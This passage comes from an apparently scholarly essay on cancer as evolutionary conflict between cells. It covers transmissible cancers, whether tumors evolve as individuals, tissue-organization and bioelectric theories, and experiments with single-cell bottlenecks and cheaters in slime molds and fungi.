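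A few cancers can outlive the animal in which they arose. In a transmissible cancer, living tumor cells pass from one animal to another, so every tumor descends from the cells of a single animal that may have died long ago. *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams*, published in 2025, lists one lineage in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least ten in bivalves (clams, mussels and their relatives). In July 2026, researchers also reported transmissible cancer in a catfish.

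| Host | Cancer | Known lineages | How it spreads | Age or discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | genital tumor | 1 | mating | several thousand years old |
| Tasmanian devils | facial tumors | 2 | biting | discovered in 1996 and 2014 |
| Bivalves, 10 species | leukemia-like disease | at least 10 | through seawater | disease first reported in the 1960s |
| Brown bullhead catfish | melanoma | at least 1 | transfer of living cells | reported in 2026 |

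That makes at least 14 lineages in 13 species. *Beyond Multilevel Selection in Cancer* (Thomas and Dujon, 2025) also includes hydra, small freshwater relatives of jellyfish. The true number of affected species is probably much higher.

The dog tumor has spread furthest. According to Discover magazine, it began moving into Europe around 1,000 years ago and reached the Americas about 500 years ago, probably in dogs aboard ships. It then spread from the Americas to Africa and India, and a single lineage of cells now lives in dogs all over the world.

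The devil tumors are much younger and far more destructive. In *The devil in more detail*, Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025) describe the one discovered in 1996 as nearly 100 percent lethal. It arose in a female and has spread from east to west across most of the species' range. *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)* reports population crashes of up to 80 percent. The other devil tumor arose independently in a male and remains in southeastern Tasmania.

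In bivalves, the cancer consists of rounded cells that circulate in the animal's blood-like fluid and later invade its tissues. During outbreaks on the East Coast of the United States in the 1980s, more than 90 percent of soft-shell clams in affected populations had the disease. *Atlantic to Pacific* (2026) documents a severe outbreak in Puget Sound, on the West Coast, and traces it to cancer cells from the East Coast.

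The catfish live in Lake Memphremagog, on the border between Vermont and Quebec. The New York Times (2026) reports that when DNA tests showed that the tumors had not come from the fish carrying them, the researchers assumed they had made a mistake and repeated the analysis, which gave the same result. According to the University of Vermont (2026), this is the first transmissible cancer found in any fish, and the first in fresh water.

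*Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* explains that a cancer can spread this way only if its cells physically reach another animal and that animal's immune system fails to reject them. Devils transfer the cells when they bite each other's faces, and clams take them in when they filter seawater. Low genetic diversity among devils, and among the dogs in which the dog tumor arose, may at first have helped the cells avoid rejection, because a genetically similar host is less likely to recognize them as foreign. Mason (2026), in *Some animals catch cancer from others in their species*, attributes the absence of such lineages in humans to our immune defenses, our genetic diversity and the fragility of cancer cells outside the body.

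Transmissible cancers support the dead-end argument in one respect. A lineage that can outlive its host has time to build one adaptation on another, as Howe and colleagues would expect. The older devil tumor makes less of the surface molecules (MHC class I) that help the immune system identify foreign cells. The younger one still makes them, according to *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers*. This difference is consistent with cancers first spreading among similar hosts and later evolving better ways to evade the immune system, though two lineages are too few to establish that order. Hosts can also evolve in response, and biologists have a chance to observe this in clams during the Puget Sound outbreak.

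These cancers are less of an exception to Gardner's equation than they seem. Reproductive value is an expectation, so one extraordinary success barely changes the value of tumor cells in general. Gardner accepts that any cancer has a tiny chance of becoming transmissible or of surviving indefinitely in a laboratory, so he calls the reproductive value of cancer cells negligible rather than zero.

It is also unclear whether a transmissible tumor should add to the soma's share at all. If the population is dogs, the dog tumor passes no genes to future generations of dogs, however many it infects. Gardner himself describes a transmissible cancer as a separate, parasitic individual, perhaps even a separate species, and no longer as a rebellion of the host's own tissues. The conflict between such a tumor and a dog is therefore one between a parasite and its host.

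Transmissible cancers are the clearest case of reversal in the sense that their cells become independent of the body they came from. Those of bivalves come closest to a return to single-celled life, because their cells drift through seawater and then live as loose cells in a host's body fluid. The dog and Tasmanian devil cancers grow as solid tumors, so their cells still live in groups after leaving the original body.

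### Are ordinary tumors ever individuals?

A tumor that stays in one patient might still be an evolving unit for as long as the patient lives. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith holds a similar view. He argued in 2009 that multicellular organisms could evolve only by "de-Darwinizing" their cells, making them so dependent on one another and on the germline that they could no longer evolve much on their own. He regards cancer as the reversal of this process.

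Germain (2012), in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, tested this idea using Godfrey-Smith's own criteria. Godfrey-Smith separates minimal Darwinian populations, which have some inherited variation in reproduction, from paradigm ones, which can evolve complex new adaptations. The difference is one of degree and depends on factors such as how much the members vary, how faithfully they pass on their traits, how much their success depends on those traits rather than luck, and how much they rely on each other.

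Cancer cells do well on some of these criteria. They mutate far more than normal cells, but not so much that they lose useful traits, since the most genetically unstable tumors are often the most aggressive. However, Germain warns against taking a tumor's variety as proof of selection. The most dangerous tumors tend to be among the most varied, whereas strong selection should have made them among the least varied, because one lineage would have outcompeted the rest.

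Some tumors also keep a reproductive division of labor. In cancers that follow the stem-cell model, a small group of cells can renew themselves indefinitely, while the fast-dividing cells they produce soon die out. Most of the tumor's cells are then evolutionary dead ends even within the tumor, as somatic cells are within the body. Myeloid leukemia seems to fit this model, but melanoma probably doesn't.

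Germain concludes that cancer cells are a minimal rather than a paradigm Darwinian population. He accepts that selection occurs among them, but thinks the existing wiring of healthy cells explains most of cancer cells' abilities better than an accumulation of many evolved changes does. This agrees with the prediction Howe and colleagues make based on how briefly a tumor lives.

In *The evolution of failure*, Lean and Plutynski (2015) reply that Germain looks too narrowly at single cells. They distinguish two ways groups can matter. Cells may survive better because of the group they belong to, or groups may found new groups at different rates. In the second sense, a tumor's fitness is its ability to seed other tumors. They suggest that competition between single cells matters most early in cancer, and that both group effects become more important later. If so, an advanced tumor would repeat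 some of the steps by which cells first formed organisms.

This suggestion has some experimental basis. Capp and colleagues describe a mouse model of small-cell lung cancer in which two types of cell spread to other organs only when they were together. In melanoma, invasive cells can travel in clusters with fast-growing cells around the rim, and the clusters seed new tumors. If a cluster carried the parent tumor's mixture of cells to a new site, the process would resemble a group producing an offspring group. Any such cooperation would still have to arise anew in each patient.

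Nobody has yet shown that metastases (tumors seeded elsewhere in the body) evolve as groups. Laplane and colleagues checked several kinds of unit against the requirements for natural selection and found that cells and organisms met all of them. Metastases clearly vary, but Laplane and colleagues left open whether the variation is heritable and whether it makes some metastases intrinsically fitter than others. To find out, researchers could compare the mix of cells in each metastasis with the mix in the tumor that seeded it, then test whether that mix affects how many further tumors the metastasis seeds.

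Thomas and Dujon doubt that metastases will pass such a test. Metastases lack clear boundaries, develop inconsistently, and don't reproduce as separate units or compete in any well-defined way. They also remain connected, since tumors release tiny packets of material called exosomes, which can prepare distant tissue for new tumors, and cells from a metastasis can return to and settle in the original tumor. Thomas and Dujon see the tumor sites in a patient as parts of one distributed system.

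They propose to explain that system by "selection for function", in which an arrangement lasts because it helps the whole persist, whether or not the whole reproduces. For example, spreading to several organs makes the cancer as a whole harder to destroy. This reasonably describes why metastatic cancer resists treatment, but it explains less than natural selection does. A system that merely persists has no offspring to inherit its improvements, so it can't build up adaptations over generations of systems.

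The proposal also needs evidence that the connections between tumor sites matter. If blocking the signals between sites made the whole cancer easier to control, by more than the effects on each site alone would predict, that would support the idea that the sites form a system. It still wouldn't make the cancer an individual in the evolutionary sense. On present evidence, the cells of an ordinary tumor briefly meet a minimal definition of an evolutionary individual, but the tumor as a whole does not.

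## Cancer as lost coordination between cells

Selection among cells can produce a tumor only if some cells can outgrow their neighbors. Some biologists think the decisive failure happens earlier, when the signals that coordinate cells within a tissue break down. On this view, mutation and selection are secondary, and a cancer cell may be a fairly ordinary cell in disordered surroundings. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* credits an early version of this view to David Smithers, who in the 1960s compared cancer to a traffic jam and argued that a lifetime spent studying engines would not explain one.

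### The tissue organization field theory

Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein developed this idea into the tissue organization field theory. They proposed it as an alternative to the somatic mutation theory, the standard view that cancer starts when mutations free one cell from the controls on its division.

Sonnenschein and Soto (2020), in *Over a century of cancer research*, hold that all cells divide and move by default, so biologists need to explain why cells in healthy tissue mostly stay still. The mutation theory, as they describe it, assumes that an animal's cells rest until something stimulates them, such as a growth factor or an oncogene (a gene that promotes cancer when altered). Single-celled organisms divide whenever conditions allow, so Sonnenschein and Soto argue that a shift to resting by default in animals would be a major evolutionary change that nobody has explained.

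Their other premise is that cancer is embryonic development gone wrong. Many organs have a working layer, such as the epithelium that lines the milk ducts, and a supporting tissue called the stroma. Signals between the two shape the organ. *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer* (Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) gives the example of chicken skin, which grows feathers over tissue from the wing and scales over tissue from the foot, wherever the skin itself came from. According to the theory, carcinogens disrupt these signals in adults, cells go back to dividing and moving, and mutations accumulate as a by-product.

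The first premise doesn't count against the mutation theory as much as Sonnenschein and Soto suggest. A mutation that disabled a brake inside the cell would also return it to dividing by default. The case for their theory therefore rests mainly on evidence that disordered tissue can start a cancer.

### Which tissue does a carcinogen act on?

Maffini, Soto and colleagues (2004), in *The stroma as a crucial target in rat mammary gland carcinogenesis*, looked for that evidence in young rats. They removed the epithelium from the rats' mammary glands and left the stroma. A month later, they injected some of the rats with a short-lived carcinogen and the rest with a harmless solution. Five days after that, they transplanted 50,000 mammary epithelial cells, some of which they had exposed to the carcinogen in a dish, into the cleared tissue.

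| Stroma | Transplanted epithelial cells | Rats with tumors after up to nine months |
|---|---|---|
| exposed | unexposed | 10 of 13 |
| exposed | exposed | 6 of 8 |
| unexposed | exposed | 0 of 10 |
| unexposed | unexposed | 0 of 6 |

Tumors appeared only where the stroma had been exposed to the carcinogen, even though they grew from the epithelial cells. Not all of the tumors were carcinomas. Carcinomas occurred in seven rats in the first group and two in the second.

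The team also looked for a mutation in the gene *Ha-ras-1* that many researchers thought caused these tumors. The mutation was missing from 3 of 17 tumors and present in all 13 stroma samples from rats that never received the carcinogen, which makes it a poor candidate for the sole cause. But the test showed only whether the mutation was present, so a few mutant cells in healthy tissue could give the same result as a tumor full of them.

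Earlier researchers, however, had produced tumors by exposing only the epithelial cells. Maffini and colleagues suggest that stray stromal cells may have contaminated those cultures, and they note that the earlier team transplanted about ten times as many cells into freshly wounded tissue.

A comparable 2005 mouse experiment with a different carcinogen found that exposing the stroma alone had no effect on how quickly tumors formed. Half the transplants of precancerous epithelial cells had produced tumors by 41 weeks when the stroma was unexposed and by 45 weeks when it was exposed. When the carcinogen reached both the cells and the stroma, that time fell from 44 weeks to 17. This faster result does not show that the epithelium was the carcinogen's target, because the stroma was exposed too.

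The rat and mouse results may be compatible. Growing the rat cells in a dish could have damaged them before the transplant, in which case the exposed stroma promoted a cancer that had already begun. Checking the cultured cells for damaged chromosomes would have tested this explanation.

### Tumor cells that became normal tissue

If disordered tissue causes cancer, orderly tissue might reverse it. In the most famous attempt to show this, in 1975, Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee injected early mouse embryos with cells from a teratocarcinoma, a tumor made partly of cells like those of an early embryo. The tumor had grown in a succession of mice for eight years. They obtained 93 normal animals. Of the first 14 they analyzed, three had tumor-derived cells in many healthy tissues. Some tumor-derived cells became working sperm.

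*Tinkering with genes and embryos* recounts that Illmensee later faced allegations of fraud over a separate claim that he had cloned three mice in 1981. The basic finding doesn't depend on his work, because another group reported in 1975 that teratocarcinoma cells could take part in normal development. But the embryo's influence on these cells has limits. In later work with three teratocarcinoma cell lines, many fetuses were abnormal, and the abnormalities were associated with a large contribution from the tumor cells.

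Teratocarcinomas are also unusual cancers. Researchers can produce one by moving a normal embryo to the wrong part of an adult's body. Mintz and Illmensee's tumor began that way, so its cells may never have had an important cancer-causing mutation. The experiment shows that malignant cells can become normal, but it is weak evidence that healthy surroundings can overcome harmful mutations.

Huang and colleagues describe liver cancer cells that formed a tumor when injected into a liver in one mass. When the same number of cells were injected into the spleen, they scattered through the liver one by one, formed no tumor, and became part of the liver's normal structure. Contact with healthy cells may explain the difference, since the scattered cells had healthy neighbors while cells in the middle of the mass touched mostly other cancer cells.

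### Levin's account of cellular goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin describes coordination between cells in terms of goals. He uses "goal" to mean a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature, so having a goal doesn't require awareness.

Levin's examples come from developing and regenerating animals. If experimenters displace the facial organs of a tadpole, its eyes and jaws move along unusual paths and stop once the face is largely normal. A salamander that loses a leg regrows it to the right size and then stops. Single cells have no property corresponding to the length of a leg, so Levin attributes the goal to the group of cells.

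Cells coordinate partly through gap junctions, channels that carry ions and small molecules directly from one cell to the next. Cells also respond to membrane voltage, the difference in electrical potential between the inside and outside of a cell. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin emphasizes gap junctions because calcium that enters a cell through one is indistinguishable from calcium released inside it, whereas an ordinary chemical signal reaches the cell's surface from outside. A cell therefore responds to a neighbor's injury much as it would to its own.

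Levin argues that when a cell loses these connections, the largest thing it can help maintain shrinks from an organ to the cell itself. The rest of the body becomes part of the environment that the cell exploits. The time scale shrinks too. Healthy cells can maintain a human body for about a century, while cancer cells may destroy it, and themselves, within a year.

On Levin's account, healthy cells are as selfish as cancer cells, but the self they maintain is larger. This can be true even though a liver cell counts as an altruist in kin selection theory, because Levin's claim is about what a cell regulates, while kin selection explains why such behavior evolved.

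Levin's account is more than a new description of cancer because it predicts that disrupting communication between cells should cause cancer even if the cells are genetically normal, and that restoring communication should suppress cancer even if they are mutated.

### Changing the voltage in tadpoles

Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested the second half of that prediction in tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. They used mutant human cancer genes, including *KRAS*, to produce tumor-like structures. The cells in these structures divided too much, had enlarged nuclei and attracted white blood cells. In some tadpoles, they also gave cells far from where the structures form extra ion channels that hyperpolarized them, making their insides more negative. Significantly fewer of these tadpoles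 developed the structures.

*Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* describes a later version in which the researchers controlled voltage with light. They could prevent the structures from forming and remove some that already had.

The first half of the prediction also has support. *Beyond Neurons*, a 2021 review, describes tadpoles in which researchers depolarized certain "instructor" cells, making their insides less negative. Genetically normal pigment cells then multiplied and invaded the blood vessels and brain, although the researchers had used no carcinogen or cancer gene. Depolarizing cells in the head was enough to affect pigment cells in the tail. Levin adds that in any one tadpole, either all the pigment cells changed or none did. A shared signal could explain this pattern, which rare mutations in separate cells would not produce.

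Human tumors also have unusual voltages. According to *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression*, normal breast cells measure about −60 millivolts and breast cancer cells from patients about −13. But dividing cells tend to be depolarized anyway, so this difference could be a result of cancer rather than a cause.

Most of the tadpole experiments come from Levin's own laboratory, and growths in a tadpole differ greatly from cancer in an adult mammal. Independent replication in mammals would strengthen the theory more than further tadpole experiments.

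It is also unclear whether the treated cells returned to a shared anatomical goal. *Xenopus Models of Cancer* reports a simpler proposal, in which hyperpolarization increases a tumor's uptake of butyrate, a small molecule that slows cell division by blocking enzymes that help control gene activity. If that is the whole mechanism, changing the voltage slows cell division in the tumor as a drug would.

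A given voltage also doesn't always have the same effect. *The Bioelectric Code* notes that when researchers depolarized parts of cut flatworms, the worms grew extra heads instead of tumors. The evidence on gap junctions is mixed too. *Nanotechnology and Cancer Bioelectricity* cites one line of cancer cells in which a lack of gap junctions was associated with more invasion, and other work in which gap junctions between tumor cells and healthy brain cells helped the cancer spread. Levin's account therefore needs to specify which connections keep a cell working with the body, because some help the tumor.

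### Driver mutations in healthy tissue

A driver mutation helps cause cancer by giving a cell lineage a growth advantage. The tadpole experiments are evidence that such mutations matter, since Chernet and Levin needed mutant genes to produce the growths they then suppressed. Drug resistance is further evidence. Imatinib, a leukemia drug, blocks one abnormal protein, and a small mutation in that protein can make the cancer resistant. Huang and colleagues accept that this resistance probably arises through ordinary Darwinian selection, though it shows what mutations do late in the disease and not how the disease starts.

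Inherited cancers are harder to explain with the field theory. Sonnenschein and Soto estimate that these make up under 2 percent of cases and note that every cell in the affected tissue, including the stroma, carries the mutation. But if an inherited mutation can disrupt a tissue, it is a cause of the cancer in these patients, not a by-product.

But healthy tissue also carries many driver mutations. In 2015, Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues sequenced 74 cancer genes in 234 small samples of normal eyelid skin from four people. Between 18 and 32 percent of the cells carried mutations that selection had favored. Huang and colleagues add that moles often carry driver mutations and rarely become cancerous. The same mutations are common in Barrett's esophagus, an abnormal lining of the gullet, and in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts. Only about 1 percent of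 Barrett's cases and 20 percent of ductal carcinomas in situ progress to cancer. Conversely, some ependymomas, a type of brain tumor, have no consistent driver mutations.

These findings refute the idea that one driver mutation is enough to cause cancer. They don't show that driver mutations are irrelevant, just as the many smokers who never get lung cancer don't show that smoking is harmless. Most versions of the mutation theory require several mutations in the same cell.

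Sonnenschein and Soto object that the theory has grown from a single oncogene to more than 300 driver genes and is now too vague to refute. This is a reasonable complaint about the theory as a whole, but researchers can still test whether cells with a particular set of mutations form tumors more often than otherwise identical cells in the same tissue.

### Putting a mutated cell back

Sonnenschein and Soto's theory predicts that a mutated cell placed in healthy tissue will behave normally, whereas they summarize the mutation theory's position as "once a cancer cell, always a cancer cell". Many supporters of the mutation theory would reject that summary, since a cell with only one or two driver mutations might stay normal for years. The theories differ more clearly over what should happen if the tissue is damaged later.

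| View | In healthy tissue | After later damage to the tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation theory, as its critics state it | forms a tumor | forms a tumor |
| Mutation theory with several steps | may stay normal | more likely to form a tumor than an unmutated cell |
| Tissue organization field theory | behaves normally | no more likely to form a tumor than an unmutated cell |
| Levin's account | behaves normally if connected | can form a tumor if it loses its connections |

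The liver experiment fits every row except the first, so the later damage is the better test. In similar experiments on mouse skin, a mutation-causing chemical produces tumors only if repeated treatment with an irritant follows. Sequencing shows that the first chemical caused mutations, which had no visible effect until the irritation began. This fits the multistep mutation theory.

Huang and colleagues reply that tumors also appear when the irritant comes first, so the mutation doesn't have to start the process. They have a fair point about the order, but the mice in both versions received a chemical that causes mutations.

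Better evidence for the field theory comes from inert materials, which caused tumors in animals when implanted as rods but not when injected as the same mass of powder. The material can't have mutated DNA directly, because the powder would have done so too. But a rod might have mutated DNA indirectly by keeping a wound inflamed for months, since inflammation can damage DNA.

### A rival theory or an earlier stage?

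Whether lost coordination competes with selection as an explanation depends on how much of a role it leaves for mutations. Sonnenschein and Soto's field theory leaves them none. In *Characterizing causality in cancer*, Rondeau, Larmonier and colleagues (2019) portrayed the theory as saying that disrupted tissue allows mutations to spread and feed back on the disorder. Sonnenschein and Soto rejected that reading and classed any theory that gives mutations a causal role as a variant of the mutation theory.

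Their 2025 article with Sui Huang is less strict, conceding that mutations can cause cancer indirectly. Because genes regulate one another, only certain patterns of gene activity are stable. Normal cell types correspond to some of these patterns, and the article proposes that cancer cells occupy others that healthy development never uses. Stress or disordered tissue can push a cell into one of these unused patterns. A mutation seldom creates a new pattern, but it can make an existing one easier to enter.

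With that concession, the two explanations fit together. Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, describe the tissue as the context that allows selection to act on a mutation or prevents it. They point out that many growth pathways have built-in brakes, so a single oncogene mutation may give a cell no net advantage. In terms of Michod's model, a defecting cell's advantage would depend on the state of the surrounding tissue rather than being fixed. In one experiment that Huang and colleagues cite, both a mutation and changes in the tissue played a part. Irradiating only the stroma of mammary glands helped unirradiated cells that already had a mutated *TP53* become cancerous.

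The claim that mutations are irrelevant conflicts with the selection-based views, and the evidence from inherited cancers, mouse skin and the tadpoles themselves is against it. The claim that tissue determines when mutated cells can multiply has much better support. It doesn't require a stored ancestral program, and it describes an earlier stage of the failure that selection later makes worse.

If this combined view is right, restoring normal signals should work best on early growths. By the time a tumor is advanced, selection may have favored cells that no longer respond to those signals. Researchers could test this by transplanting cells from early and late stages of the same tumor into healthy tissue and comparing how many become normal.

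## Whether starting from a single cell is enough

A cancer patient's children normally start life without the tumor's defects, because each child grows from a single fertilized egg. Biologists call this kind of life cycle a single-cell bottleneck. David Queller, Stuart West and Roberta Fisher, who study social evolution, argue that growing as a clone from one cell aligns the interests of a body's cells almost completely, which would make cancer an accident in a group with almost no conflict. Buss and Michod think that bodies also had to evolve ways of controlling the mutants that arise as they grow, which would mean that any large body is in danger without such controls.

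### The case for relatedness

Bourke describes Queller's division of the major transitions into two kinds. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners, as when one cell engulfed the ancestor of mitochondria. Fraternal transitions join relatives, as when cells stayed together after dividing. In a fraternal transition, kin selection can favor sterile cells.

Living species fit this view. Fisher, Cornwallis and West found that obligate multicellularity has evolved only where groups form by cell division, rather than by separate cells gathering, as in the slime mold *Dictyostelium* (cited in Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024, *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*).

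In a parallel case among insects, colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where each queen mated with one male for life, according to the 2022 review by Howe and colleagues. A worker in such a colony is as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring. In many of these species, queens later began mating with several males, which lowered relatedness. By then the workers could no longer found colonies of their own, so they had little to gain by leaving. High relatedness may matter more for the origin of a new individual than for its survival.

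The comparison between species supports growth by cell division more directly than it supports the single-cell bottleneck. A group can grow by division and then reproduce by splitting in two, without passing through a single cell. Finding out what the bottleneck adds requires tracking what happens to mutants.

### What the bottleneck does to mutants

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a parent's cells are defecting cells, and that each offspring starts from *N* of the parent's cells, chosen at random. The average offspring starts with the same fraction *p* of defecting cells, whatever *N* is. But *N* determines how much the offspring differ from one another. The variance of the fraction among offspring is

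*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

If 2 percent of the parent's cells are defecting, the results are as follows:

| Founding cells (*N*) | Variance among offspring | Offspring with no defecting cells | Offspring made only of defecting cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0196 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.00196 | 82% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 0.0000196 | about 2 in a billion | practically none |

With one founding cell, 2 percent of the offspring consist entirely of defecting cells, which have no cooperating cells to exploit. If these offspring function badly, selection between organisms removes them. With a thousand founding cells, the average offspring gets 20 defecting cells, and nearly all offspring get between 10 and 32. Because the offspring differ so little, selection between organisms has almost no variation to act on, while the defecting cells can keep multiplying inside each one.

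The bottleneck moves variation from within bodies to between them rather than removing it. When *N* cells found each offspring, 1/*N* of the variation among the parent's cells ends up between offspring, and the rest stays within them.

Now suppose that a body made only of defecting cells leaves a fraction *s* fewer offspring than a normal body, with mixed bodies in proportion. Suppose also that defecting cells have a small advantage *a* over their neighbors in getting into the next generation. Selection between bodies then lowers the share of defecting cells by about *s* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Selection inside bodies raises it by about *a* × *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*N*). Defecting cells gain overall if

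*a*(*N* − 1) > *s*

When *N* is 1, the left side is zero, so no advantage inside the body is large enough. When *N* is 1,000 and defecting bodies leave half as many offspring, an advantage of 0.05 percent is enough.

This calculation exaggerates the danger of large propagules (the cells or clumps of cells from which offspring grow) because it assumes that all parents carry the same share of defecting cells. Real parents differ, which gives selection between organisms more variation to act on. The calculation also leaves out the new mutations that arise in every body, including one that starts from a single cell.

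The bottleneck fails if bodies made only of defecting cells do better than normal ones. In that case *s* is negative, and by the inequality, defecting cells spread even when *N* is 1. This is why cooperation could collapse in Michod's model even though every organism began as one cell.

Large propagules can cause problems even if no cell has a selfish advantage. In *Emergence of self-reinforcing information bottlenecks in multilevel selection*, Smith, Laneuville and Guttenberg (2015) simulated colonies of 100 cells, where each colony needed ten genes to survive. Cells sometimes lost a gene when they divided, but a colony could survive as long as each gene remained in at least one cell.

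At first, colonies with large propagules did better, because a colony founded by a single cell died if that cell lacked any of the ten genes. But large propagules carried damaged cells along with intact ones, so gene losses built up over the generations. Eventually no cell in these colonies had all ten genes, and their survival fell in steps as they came to depend on two, three or more types of cell. Losses could not build up in colonies founded by single cells, because only an intact cell could found a surviving colony.

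Once cells had come to depend on one another's genes, a colony with large propagules could not easily switch to single founding cells, since none of its cells could found a viable colony alone. Smith and colleagues found that the switch became easier if cells could pass genes to one another. This suggests that a single-cell bottleneck evolves more easily early, before cells become dependent in this way.

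### Slime molds that stopped cooperating

Kin selection theory predicts that cooperation will break down if cells in a group are no longer close relatives. *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* (Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues, 2011) tested this in *Dictyostelium discoideum*. About 20 percent of the amoebae that gather into a fruiting body die to form its stalk.

The team started 24 lines from a single laboratory clone. In each round, they spread about a million thoroughly mixed spores on a plate and let them hatch, feed and form fruiting bodies. A new mutant was therefore likely to share a fruiting body with cells that lacked its mutation.

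Walker, Sherpa and colleagues later sequenced these lines and summarize the outcome in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023). After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor by putting more than their share of cells into the spores. On average, 31 percent of the clones in a line could no longer build a fruiting body by themselves, and in one line 69 percent could not. These clones survived only by using the stalks of others. When the team mixed these clones with the ancestor, total spore production fell rapidly as the clones' share of the mix rose.

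Such clones are absent, or nearly absent, from nature. *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis) reports that researchers found none among more than 2,000 wild clones. *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gilbert, Foster and colleagues, 2007) explains that high relatedness separates cheaters from cooperators, which limits the opportunities to cheat and exposes groups of cheaters to selection.

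To find out how often such mutants arise, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues also grew 90 lines in which they picked one amoeba at random to start each new plate. This gave selection little chance to remove harmful mutations. After almost a thousand generations per line, or roughly 90,000 altogether, every line could still form fruiting bodies. Such mutants therefore probably arise at a rate below one in 30,000 per generation.

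From this limit, the team estimated that one amoeba's descendants could divide for at least 100 generations between bottlenecks before cheaters became a problem, which would be more than enough to build a colony the size of a blue whale.

This is good evidence that a bottleneck can protect cooperation over many generations, but the whale comparison goes further than the data. The estimate covers only mutants that lose the ability to form fruiting bodies, and a whale's cells can go wrong in many other ways. The estimate also addresses only whether cheaters would spread from one colony to the next, and they could still harm a particular colony.

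Walker and colleagues found evidence that selection rather than chance spread the mutants. The gene *grlG* had mutated independently in 14 of the 24 lines. In the lines with mutations in the first half of the gene, about 89 percent of the clones that could not form fruiting bodies carried the mutation, compared with 4 percent of those that could. Mutations in the second half also spread but were not clearly linked to the loss of fruiting bodies. Walker and colleagues suggest that these mutations may have helped cells cheat without making them dependent on others.

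The team also examined nine lines from a similar experiment in which researchers moved the amoebae to fresh plates every 48 hours, before they could form fruiting bodies. After 30 rounds, none of the clones had completely lost the ability to form them, though about 3 percent made deformed ones. The mutants therefore seem to have spread because of an advantage inside fruiting bodies rather than because they fed or divided better. The comparison is imperfect because these lines came from wild strains and the original 24 came from a laboratory strain.

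### A fungus with and without fusion

In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) evolved lines of the fungus *Neurospora crassa* with high and low relatedness side by side, which the slime mold study did not do. The fungus grows as a network of threads, and neighboring colonies can fuse. Nuclei move freely through parts of the network, so the units that cooperate or cheat are mostly nuclei rather than cells.

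The researchers kept eight lines of a normal strain, whose colonies fused, and eight lines of a mutant strain that could not fuse. They spread the spores so densely that the young colonies touched. The normal colonies in each culture all merged into one colony whose nuclei came from many spores, while each mutant spore grew into a separate colony of identical nuclei.

After 31 transfers, spore production had fallen in all eight lines that could fuse, to a third of the ancestor's level on average, but had not changed significantly in the lines that could not. Each line that could fuse contained at least one type that made fewer spores when grown alone, and most of these types outcompeted the ancestor when mixed with it.

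Both sets of lines passed through single-celled spores at every transfer. In the lines that could fuse, colonies lost the benefit of this bottleneck as soon as they merged. Starting from one cell therefore protects cooperation only if the growing body keeps outsiders from joining it. Wild *Neurospora* has recognition genes that limit fusion to close relatives.

In the sea squirt *Botryllus*, which can fuse with others of its species, some strains stop helping to build the shared body after fusion and survive only in its stem cells and reproductive organs. The cancers that spread between dogs similarly get around the single-cell bottleneck by entering a body that did not grow from the same egg.

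The evolved types could also cheat without fusing, however. Bastiaans and colleagues tested three of them against a version of the ancestor that could not fuse with them. The cheaters lost their advantage but did not do much worse than the ancestor, even though two of them produced about 64 and 7 times fewer spores than it did when grown alone. The researchers suggest that these types fed on substances that their neighbors leaked, or on the contents of cells that died after failed attempts to fuse.

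The cheaters also didn't destroy cooperation completely, since seven of the eight lines still contained cooperative types after ten more transfers. In one of these lines, the cheater had an advantage only when it was rare, which would stop it from taking over.

### When cheating is not the explanation

Changing relatedness can also change which strains succeed for reasons other than cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains of *Dictyostelium* and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low. They controlled relatedness by spreading the spores thinly or densely, which gave average relatedness within fruiting bodies of 0.82 and 0.31 respectively.

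After ten rounds of fruiting, the same strain dominated all twelve high-relatedness populations. That strain and two others dominated all twelve low-relatedness populations. There was no clear evidence that the two extra strains survived by cheating. None of the three winners took more than its share of spores when mixed with the five losers, and neither extra strain clearly cheated the one that won everywhere, though one came close to a statistically significant advantage over it.

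The three winners tended to produce more spores or form fruiting bodies sooner. This helps explain why they beat the other five, but not why only one of them did well at high relatedness. Saxer and colleagues suspect that the strains also compete in some unknown way while feeding.

Their results are compatible with those of Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues. Wild strains come from populations with high relatedness, where selection has probably already removed the most destructive cheaters, and ten rounds leave less time for new ones to spread. But the study gives reason not to treat every difference between high and low relatedness as evidence of cheating.

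Cheaters can also gain in more than one way, as Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017) discovered by accident in *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?* They treated each plate of *Dictyostelium* as an organism and started it with 1 percent cheaters that could not form fruiting bodies alone. On some plates, the amoebae grew outward from the center, which tends to keep relatives together. On others, the researchers spread them evenly. They then founded the next plate with spores from either one spot or 16 scattered spots.

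Over five cycles of growth, the cheaters did not increase when the spores came from one spot. With spores from scattered spots, they increased on four of six plates when the amoebae started out evenly spread, and on all six when growth began in the center. Inglis and colleagues had expected growth from the center to help control cheating, but their cheater also divided faster than its ancestor, and outward growth gave it more generations to use that advantage.

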